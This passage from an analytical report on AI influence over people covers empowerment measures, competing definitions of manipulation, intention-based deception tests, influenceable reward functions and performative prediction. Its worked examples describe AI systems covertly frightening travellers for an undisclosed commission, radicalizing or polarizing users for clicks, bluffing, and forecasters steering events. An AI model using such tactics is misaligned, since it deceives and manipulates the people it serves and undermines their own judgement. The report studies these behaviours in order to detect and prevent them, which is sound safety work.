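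Lanzetti and colleagues also found that people running a survey may observe even less than the recommender does. In one case that they solve exactly, users' original opinions and the recommendations come from the same bell curve, and each user gets one random recommendation, repeated forever. If the original opinions exert a pull close to zero, every user drifts to their own recommendation. The average squared change is twice the variance of the original opinions, as much as if everyone had swapped opinions with a stranger. But the overall distribution of opinions ends up exactly as it began, so polls before and after would find no change, and an evaluator would have to follow individuals to detect the steering.

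### Measuring reach in bits

Controllability in the strict sense gives a yes or a no, and it assumes linear equations. Empowerment is a measure of reach that needs neither the equations nor a list of states worth reaching. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to its own sensors at a later time. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(outputs; later observation)

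where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the outputs reduces uncertainty about the later observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its outputs.

Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it later observes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives empowerment as log₂N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable results. An assistant with four messages that produce four different reactions has 2 bits. If two of the messages always get the same reaction, only three results are distinguishable, and empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits. Noise also lowers empowerment. If an assistant has two messages that should get different reactions, and the reader gives the reaction expected for the other message one time in ten, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

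The original definition of empowerment assumes the agent chooses its whole sequence of outputs in advance. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prefer a later definition that lets each output depend on the observations so far and counts only the information that flows from outputs to observations. This definition suits a conversational agent better, because such an agent's power comes largely from reacting to what it observes.

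*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that researchers often mix up. Potential empowerment is the control an agent could have from where it is, and effective empowerment is the control its actual behaviour exerts. In the paper's example, a hiker has the most potential empowerment at the top of a mountain, where every trail is available, and exerts effective empowerment by walking down one of them. Similarly, an assistant has the most potential empowerment over a user who trusts it completely. It may never exert that control, but someone deciding whether the assistant is safe would want to know that it could.

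Effective empowerment is easier to estimate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from the text of an agent's interactions. A neural network first converts descriptions into vectors, placing different wordings of the same situation close together. Other networks then score how well a later observation fits the present situation, with and without the agent's action, and the average difference between the two scores is the estimate. In small games where the true value can be computed, the estimates had a rank correlation with it of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by boxes scored low when the boxes were fixed and higher when it could push them.

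Song and colleagues also tested agents that browse the web and use software tools, and found that empowerment correlates with task success. They did not measure how far an agent can change a person's beliefs. The same method could in principle measure this, given enough conversations and a proxy for the belief.

An agent's empowerment in bits is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Empowerment includes only effects that come back to the agent's sensors, so if an assistant ruins a friendship and never observes the result, that effect adds nothing to its empowerment. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by defining empowerment with the state in place of the observation, although they still have to estimate it from observed text. The measure also leaves out how much each effect matters. An agent that can choose any of 1,024 wallpapers for someone's phone has 10 bits of empowerment, while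 an agent that can decide whether that person votes has 1. Relatedly, Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with continuous states, an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily large while its ability to adapt to a particular reward is arbitrarily small.

### Who is controlling whom

Most work that applies control theory to language models treats the model as the system being controlled rather than as the controller. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies which outputs a user can force from a model with a short prompt. For passages from Wikipedia, prompts of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer could steer the model to the true next token more than 97% of the time. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for any meaningful sentence, some starting input almost surely leads the model to it.

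Recent work mostly continues in that direction. *GenCtrl* (2026) formalizes dialogue as a control process in which the user's prompts are the control inputs. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, and its categories cover models that help engineers design controllers and control methods that keep a model's behaviour within bounds. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) comes closest to the reverse case, though its aim is to control the model. It divides a generative model into processes at several timescales. At the slowest, the model emits an action, the world responds, and the response becomes the next input. In the paper's example, the world is a customer booking a flight.

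Both readings are mathematically valid because, as Abel and colleagues point out, swapping actions and observations turns any agent into an environment and any environment into an agent. They define plasticity as the extent to which an agent's observations shape what it does, and prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. Take the person as the agent, and suppose for simplicity that the AI is all they observe. Then the person's capacity to respond to what the AI tells them equals the AI's empowerment over them. Reducing an assistant's empowerment over a person to zero would therefore make the assistant useless, because a person who learns something from it and acts on it has, in this sense, given it power.

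Research on how people use computers tends to treat both sides as controllers. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) models the loop as a negotiation in which the person and the computer are each other's environment, and each tries to infer the other's hidden state. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) likewise describes people and AI systems as coupled control loops, each comparing what it perceives with a reference. The recommender models above don't treat users as controllers, since they give users an opinion and perhaps an anchor but no goals of their own.

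### How badly people fit the equations

People's beliefs do not respond linearly to messages, as the belief equation assumes. The equation can give impossible values, since a message of strength 0 would eventually take belief to −0.2, which is off the scale. It also fits evidence from real conversations poorly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs message by message while a language model tried to persuade them, and sorted 84 of the traces into two groups. In 44 of them belief barely moved, and in the other 40 it shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. In the invented equation, belief never drifts back under a constant message. To match these traces, the equation would need at least one more state, perhaps for novelty that wears off, and different parameters for different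 people.

Non-linearity can also make feedback move belief away from its target. Suppose that messages stronger than 0.7 start to annoy the person, so that a message of 0.8 has the effect of one of 0.6, and 0.9 the effect of 0.5. The highest belief the agent can now sustain in the person is 0.5. Because belief stays below the target, the earlier rule keeps adding to u, which annoys the person more and lowers belief further. The agent fails to control the person's belief but still puts them under more and more pressure. A cleverer agent would notice that belief was falling and try something else.

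People also learn, as those who interacted with Sagheb and colleagues' robots did. This changes f itself, so a plan that once worked may later fail. Adding suspicion to the state can account for this, but it introduces more unknowns than anyone could measure. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) describes controlling opinions with an explicit model as infeasible in practice, since it requires perfect knowledge of the state and the dynamics. The paper keeps that method as a benchmark and also develops a controller that works without a model.

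These objections are weaker than they look because of that last step. They count heavily against the particular numbers and against any claim that an agent can put a person's beliefs wherever it likes, but much less against steering by feedback, because an agent that observes reactions can do without a correct model of the person. It has to be able to tell whether the last thing it tried helped, and to adjust faster than the person changes. Both conditions will hold for some people on some subjects and fail for others.

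I think a control loop can do harm without intending anything. I agree with Chin and colleagues that a thermostat does not set its own goals, since the homeowner chooses the temperature. One could object that if manipulation requires intention, such a loop cannot manipulate anybody, and the word "control" wrongly implies a bad actor. But the belief in the worked example ends up at 0.6 whether the target came from a sponsor, a scheming machine, or a training process that happened to reward that value. An engineer can therefore predict where the belief will go without settling the question of intention.

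The indirect route is the most robust finding because it doesn't depend on particular numbers. If an agent's outputs affect trust, and trust affects belief, then the agent can affect belief through trust, whether or not the effects are linear. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this influence is and for whom.

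## Deciding which influence counts as manipulation

A control model shows how much an agent can influence a person, but not whether it should. Judging an agent therefore also requires a criterion for manipulation, and the criteria in use lead to different judgments even in ordinary cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) separates the problem of identification (which forms of influence are manipulative) from the problem of evaluation (when manipulation is wrong and why).

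Three cases illustrate the differences. In the *polarizing feed*, the simulated news recommender described earlier shows left-leaning readers right-wing articles because this raises their later clicks on left-wing ones. In the *crash stories*, a travel assistant earns an undisclosed commission on train tickets. When someone is about to book a flight, it tells them about several real, recent plane crashes. In the *maths tutor*, a program picks the order of exercises and is rewarded in training when students learn more. The students don't know how it picks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives simpler versions of the crash stories and the tutor.

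### Four kinds of criterion

**Bypassing reason.** On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. If that means reasoning plays no part at all, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising, almost nothing counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration. None would count, because the target still thinks about what to do.

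In *Manipulation*, Robert Noggle uses a less demanding definition, on which manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The crash stories fit, since the traveller ends up more afraid of flying than the risk warrants. A guilt trip fits if the person feels guiltier than they have reason to. Well-ordered exercises do not fit. But somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, which is easy when crash statistics show the risk and much harder when a reader is angry at the other side's newspaper. An influential related account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticizes, depends instead on what the *manipulator* thinks the norms of belief, desire or emotion are. A recommender that stores six click counts has no view about norms, so on that account it could not manipulate anyone.

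*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the idea measurable for developers. It distinguishes process harm, which is the subverting of someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, but outcome harm only if it succeeds. A traveller who dismisses the crash stories and flies anyway has suffered only process harm. Developers can therefore look for manipulative behaviour before release, when there are no real outcomes to study.

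The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists consider manipulation intrinsically harmful because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. That reason applies better to successful manipulation than to failed attempts.

**Hidden intent.** In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on concealment. They say manipulation involves covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. They treat its morality separately, because a hidden aim can be harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on a chatbot, or can be meant for the user's good.

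The crash stories count as manipulation because the assistant did not disclose its commission. Disclosure would give the traveller a reason for scepticism, but the stories would be just as frightening. A test based on concealment also misses open pressure. Most people would call a companion chatbot manipulative if it sent a reproachful message whenever its user logged off, even though it would be hiding nothing.

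Some definitions combine several conditions. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for language models, counts influence as manipulation only if it is strategic and covert, interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, and serves the manipulator's predefined goals. Requiring all of these conditions reduces false alarms but misses more cases. It excludes the reproachful messages, because they are not covert, and the polarizing feed, because it has no predefined goal for anyone's politics.

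**Incentive, intent, covertness and harm.** Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They describe four properties that a definition could use:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
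- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they otherwise would have.

Each condition causes problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, and a language model can learn manipulation from novels without being rewarded for it. Without an intent condition, a single harmful action that a system tries at random during training would count as manipulation. Without a harm condition, some definitions would make the maths tutor a manipulator, because its purpose is to change students' minds. But harm has to be measured against a baseline, because people's views also change without AI. For a recommender, the baseline could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

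Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. I don't think this works for the reproachful chatbot, because the paper describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the user can still log off.

Legal definitions may also require a minimum level of harm. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". One frightened traveller on a train is unlikely to meet that standard. The polarizing feed might meet it if small harms add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that they can, and gives the example of years lost to mindless scrolling.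 Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold in their experiments, partly because deliberately causing participants real harm would be unethical. Evaluators therefore have to infer from small effects whether an influence would meet the legal threshold.

Legal rules also differ on intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the Act's term "purposefully" as requiring a systematic pattern rather than chance. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests inferring intent from the designer, product or user, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. US law requires intent for financial market manipulation but UK law does not, according to Carroll and colleagues.

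| Criterion | Polarizing feed | Crash stories | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Depends on whether the articles inform readers or only anger them | Yes | No |
| Hidden intent | Yes, if readers have no reason to suspect it | Yes, until the assistant discloses the commission | No, if students know the aim is learning |
| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Harm is disputed, the rest are plausible | All four, if the traveller ends up worse off | Incentive and intent, some covertness, no harm |
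| Significant harm | Only if small harms add up | Very unlikely | No |

I think it's best to identify manipulation by the process of influence and use harm to judge how severe it is. If influence had to cause a certain amount of harm to count as manipulation, an assistant could slightly frighten a million travellers and it wouldn't count. For the same reason, this report's working definition includes *weakening* a person's reasoning as well as bypassing it, which covers the reproachful chatbot.

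### Intention and deception without mind-reading

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether an AI's outputs can be manipulative when no human intends the influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to the AI itself. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

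In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the main condition is

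expected score of π ≤ expected score of π̂, with the intended outcomes fixed as they would be under π

A further condition says that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, which excludes side effects.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates this with a game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the move but not the signaller's strength decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

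In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller's average score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If it honestly retreated when weak, it would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But if the opponent were certain not to attack, the signaller would average 3 by being honest, which is more than 2.9. So by this definition, it bluffs with the intention of preventing an attack.

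Sahbane and colleagues say that one agent deceives another about a claim when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. They also define belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. The weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception. The travel assistant could also meet them without saying anything false, if the traveller concludes that flying is unusually dangerous while the assistant's other outputs treat it as safe. Carroll and colleagues classify deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Akbulut and colleagues.

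Intention alone does not identify manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content and has access to the user's preference. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches that preference, so the recommender can earn the maximum score either by matching the preference or by always showing addictive content. It intends the user to watch in both cases, and the difference lies in how it gets them to watch.

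Because the test depends on behaviour, an evaluator can apply it without examining the agent's internals, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. A user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about chewing aspirin, and it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

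The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about. An evaluator has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that matters, which is difficult in a conversation.

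### Why a person's preferences can't settle it

It is tempting to let the person decide, and to accept any influence they are glad of. But influence can change what they are glad of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as in an ordinary decision process. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states θ, which include any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge things. R_θ is the score the person would give in cognitive state θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and next cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

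In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would originally score being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the same action at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original view. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories for H steps, and each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total is

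−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two and +100 for three. If the horizon is longer than two steps, a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as they occur will convert him. Bob's original self would score the same H steps at −100H, and his converted self at +100H.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous in this way, and the ambiguity can't be resolved from the numbers alone. If the example involved swimming lessons for someone who fears water instead of conspiracy theories, with every number the same, many people would want the system to go ahead.

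Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. They also use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards converting Bob at horizons above two |
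| Final reward | The person's at the end | It rewards converting Bob even at a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in Bob's conspiracy beliefs if he starts with them, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on those selves, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
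| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their judgement develops | It often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | It makes systems less capable and still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one self chosen as correct | Someone has to choose that self, and the system may still push the person away from it |
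| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than without the system | It often allows only inaction, as with Bob |

Some current methods resemble notions in this table. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning are closest to real-time reward. Standard training on human ratings can resemble final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. (Shortening the horizon removes Bob's problem but not every other incentive to influence people.)

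These examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the designer knows how Bob would judge everything in either cognitive state, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Real designers know less, so their problem is harder. Still, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

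### When an aligned assistant hides something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that another simple rule, that an assistant must never reduce what a person can see, is too strict. In their games, a person and an assistant each see part of the situation and share the same reward, but only the person knows the reward at the start. An action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects on the world and the immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal.

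They found three reasons for a fully aligned assistant to interfere:

- **It knows something it cannot say.** A user lists ten versions of a software package. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's system, but can only hide entries, so its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the user unlimited messages at no cost.
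- **It needs to learn what the person wants.** A user has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, so that the choice reveals a preference it can use later. This reason disappears if the two can communicate freely. It also disappears if the user plays optimally, but that could mean picking a computer as a coded message, which few people would do.
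- **The person makes mistakes.** A user must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. Suppose the user picks an option of expected value v with probability proportional to exp(v). The summary makes it a choice between 4 and 0, and the user earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, the average is about 3.86, because the user often gets the choice between 1 and 0 wrong. This reason disappears if the user always picks the better option.

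In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even when an assistant can send text. They have not tested the theory on real people.

The paper avoids the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. A user who knows that the list leaves out incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. It therefore makes more sense to judge the rule for hiding things, and whether the user knows it, than to judge each omission. The results don't excuse a real assistant that hides things, because they assume the assistant shares the user's goals, and an evaluator is usually trying to find out whether it does.

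### A checklist and some cases it leaves open

1. **What changes in the person, and compared with what?** Name the baseline, such as a chronological feed.
2. **Does the influence work by informing them?** If it relies on fear, guilt, fatigue or one-sided evidence to produce a reaction that the facts don't support, treat it as manipulation.
3. **Would it still work if they knew the aim, the sponsor and the rule for choosing what to show?** If not, it probably gets around their judgement.
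4. **Would the agent behave differently if the outcome were guaranteed?** If so, that is evidence of intent, and the behaviour is less likely to be an accident.
5. **Does the objective reward the change?** If so, expect the behaviour to appear or return, even if tests have not found it.
6. **Did the person agree beforehand, and do they approve afterwards?** Carroll and colleagues suggested asking both questions in 2023. Later approval is not enough on its own, because the converted Bob would give it too.
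7. **How much harm does it do, and to how many people?** Use this to judge severity and check legal thresholds.

The crash stories fail the second question. The maths tutor passes it, and would probably still work if the students knew how it chose exercises. The polarizing feed can't be classified yet, because its simulated readers have click probabilities but no reasons, so there is no way to tell whether the articles informed them.

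Graphic pictures of smoking-related disease are also hard to classify. They work through disgust and may give a smoker no new information, but the disgust could be proportionate to the danger. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. This method makes little use of their reasoning, although many would approve of the result.

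Sometimes there is no neutral way to present information. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate", and a medical assistant has to put one of these figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where bumping into people is unavoidable but deliberately bumping a rival out of the door is still wrong. By that reasoning, an assistant that picks whichever wording gets more patients to agree is manipulating them. It is less clear whether an assistant that gives both figures but always starts with survival is doing so too.

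## Checking whether the objective rewards manipulation

A developer can answer the fifth question on the checklist, whether the objective rewards the change, before training anything. To do this, the developer lists what the agent's outputs affect and what the score depends on, then joins the two lists in one drawing. The check applies to any kind of agent because it concerns only the task.

### Following the arrows

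The drawing is called a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use it to work out what an agent would gain by influencing. One node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes something before it chooses. For the news assistant, the arrows are

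original opinions → click history → articles shown

original opinions → later opinions

articles shown → later opinions → clicks

articles shown → clicks

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can get more reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

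One path in the diagram runs from "articles shown" directly to clicks, which is what the designers want. Another runs through the reader's later opinions, so the diagram admits an incentive to control what the reader believes. It admits no incentive to control the reader's original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the articles, even though the assistant would get more clicks from a reader who had always been predictable.

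The formal definition compares two expected scores. The first is what the best policy earns. The second is what it would earn if everything stayed the same except the variable in question, which takes the value it would have had after some other output. If the two differ for every best policy, the incentive exists. Suppose that the best policy for the "strong left" reader in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is ten right-wing articles and then twenty left-wing ones, for 16 expected clicks. Keep those thirty articles, but give the reader the opinions they would have had after left-wing articles only. The twenty left-wing articles now bring in 8 clicks instead of 15, and the total drops to 9. The other seven clicks depended on changing the reader. (The theorem covers a single decision, and here the choice of a whole policy counts as one.)

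If the diagram is right and contains no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers turn out to be. A path is a reason to investigate, because some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the real numbers might not. For example, the centrists in the same simulation clicked at the same rates whatever they saw, so the assistant had nothing to gain by changing them.

Small changes to the score can add or remove paths. With a horizon of one, the article's effect on opinions no longer affects the score, because the reader clicks before reading it, although an alarming headline could still influence the click. If the developer replaces clicks with star ratings, the path through opinions returns even at a horizon of one, because people rate an article after reading it. The same path exists for language models trained on people's feedback.

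Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to redesign their recommender, rewarding it for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences instead of for real clicks. This removes the arrow from later opinions to the reward, while still rewarding the recommender for finding articles the user would like. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommender influenced them. If its training data include clicks that people made after an hour of the recommender's choices, its predictions already reflect the effect of those choices. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. A team that later retrained the click model every month on new data would restore the path from later opinions to the reward, even if it left the recommender unchanged.

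### Which paths matter, and what the test misses

Most useful agents have several of these incentives. A tutor scored on exam results, for example, has an incentive to influence what its students know. So a developer also has to decide which variables the agent should have no reason to control.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these variables delicate state, meaning parts of the state that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs. A reward can be hard to write because there may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, or because nobody may trust the designers to write one down. The law may also forbid it, as when the variable is the market price of an asset. Finally, the reward may be unenforceable. If the variable is the program that calculates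 the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even while others try to influence them in many different ways. The field experiment on X is some evidence against this, since the feed shifted attitudes with no sign that clicks were the reason.

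The largest gap in the path test is that it misses side effects, since an agent can change a variable that has no path to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalized by the content that most interests them, given their present views. A recommender rewarded only according to the user's original preferences would still show that content and radicalize the user, even though the diagram would correctly show no incentive to influence the user's later views.

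The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path that adds one click a year looks the same in the diagram as one that adds seven clicks in thirty articles. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the diagram's quality depends on how well its author knows what causes what. They point out that many arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. The arrow from the click log to the reward does, but somebody has to discover the arrow from an article to a reader's beliefs. Diagrams are also poor at representing relationships that change over time, as when somebody gives the office assistant new permissions.

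Ward and colleagues distinguish an instrumental control incentive from an intention. The incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control of a variable, while intention concerns why an agent chose its policy. Both require that the agent's decision can affect the outcome and that the outcome can affect the agent's score. If either link is missing, the agent can have neither.

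### When accuracy is the only goal

It might seem that a system that only makes predictions has no reason to steer anyone. Several researchers have proposed "oracle" AIs for this reason, which would answer questions and pursue nothing else. But if people react to a prediction, the diagram contains

forecast → event → accuracy score

and the path runs through the event.

Take a newspaper's forecast that a certain bill will pass. Legislators read it, and some of them join the side they expect to win. Suppose that announcing probability p makes the bill pass with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecaster's score is its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bill passes and p² if it fails, and lower is better. On average this comes to

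q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is.

| Forecast p | Resulting chance q | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
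| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is self-consistent, meaning that the bill passes with the announced probability, but it gets the worst score. The forecaster does best by announcing 0% or 100%. Either forecast is off by ten percentage points, but it scores better because announcing it makes the outcome of an open vote nearly certain. Both score equally well, so an accident of training could decide whether the bill passes.

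*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formalization of this problem. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively *stable* if it is the best model for the data it causes, and performatively *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it causes. In the table, 50% is stable, while 0% and 100% are optimal.

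Different training methods lead to different solutions. Suppose the newspaper starts by announcing 90% and each time replaces its forecast with the rate it last observed. Its forecasts go 90%, 82%, 75.6% and so on, moving a fifth of the remaining distance to 50% each time. A method that tried out whole policies and kept the best-scoring one would end up at 0% or 100%. Both methods use the same squared error, so a developer who reads only the loss function can't tell which forecast the system will settle on.

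How much influence does a forecast need before this happens? Write the chance of the event as 0.5 + a(p − 0.5), where a is the strength of the influence. The expected squared error is then

0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)²

Retraining approaches the 50% forecast as long as a is below 1. That forecast has the best score when a is below 0.5 and the worst when a is above 0.5, so between 0.5 and 1, retraining settles on the forecast with the worst score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which the two thresholds also differ by a factor of two.

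Weaker influence can still reward exaggeration when the event isn't evenly balanced. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of p makes the chance of the event 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.5). The self-consistent forecast is about 63%, but the best-scoring forecast is 70%, and the event then happens 65% of the time.

Much of this literature treats the performative optimum as the goal. Miller and colleagues develop algorithms for reaching it, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. That goal makes sense for a collision warning, but in a system that predicts a reader's politics, it rewards manipulation. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* points out that the theory also abstracts away the relationship between a prediction and the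 action somebody takes on it. That omission matters for recommenders because they influence people through what they show.

People react to predictions even when the predictions are fake. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41 of 100 people took only box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had set the contents. The AI's predictions were not real. In a further study, 201 people played five rounds against an "AI" that always made the same prediction, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the players changed their choices. The rise came mainly from people for whom it always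 predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they also had a financial reason to switch to taking both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can make a predictor look accurate than that people obey its predictions.

Good accuracy is no evidence that a system hasn't influenced people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows formally how to find predictors that shape the data even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

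### Trying to repair the scoring rule

Squared error is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward manipulation when forecasts influence the event, and constructs rules that avoid this in a model with audits.

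*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for events with two outcomes, if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, some proper rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as the designer likes. No proper rule guarantees this for events with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the stakes under such a rule vary enormously. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 67% and a few cents for the same mistake near 50%.

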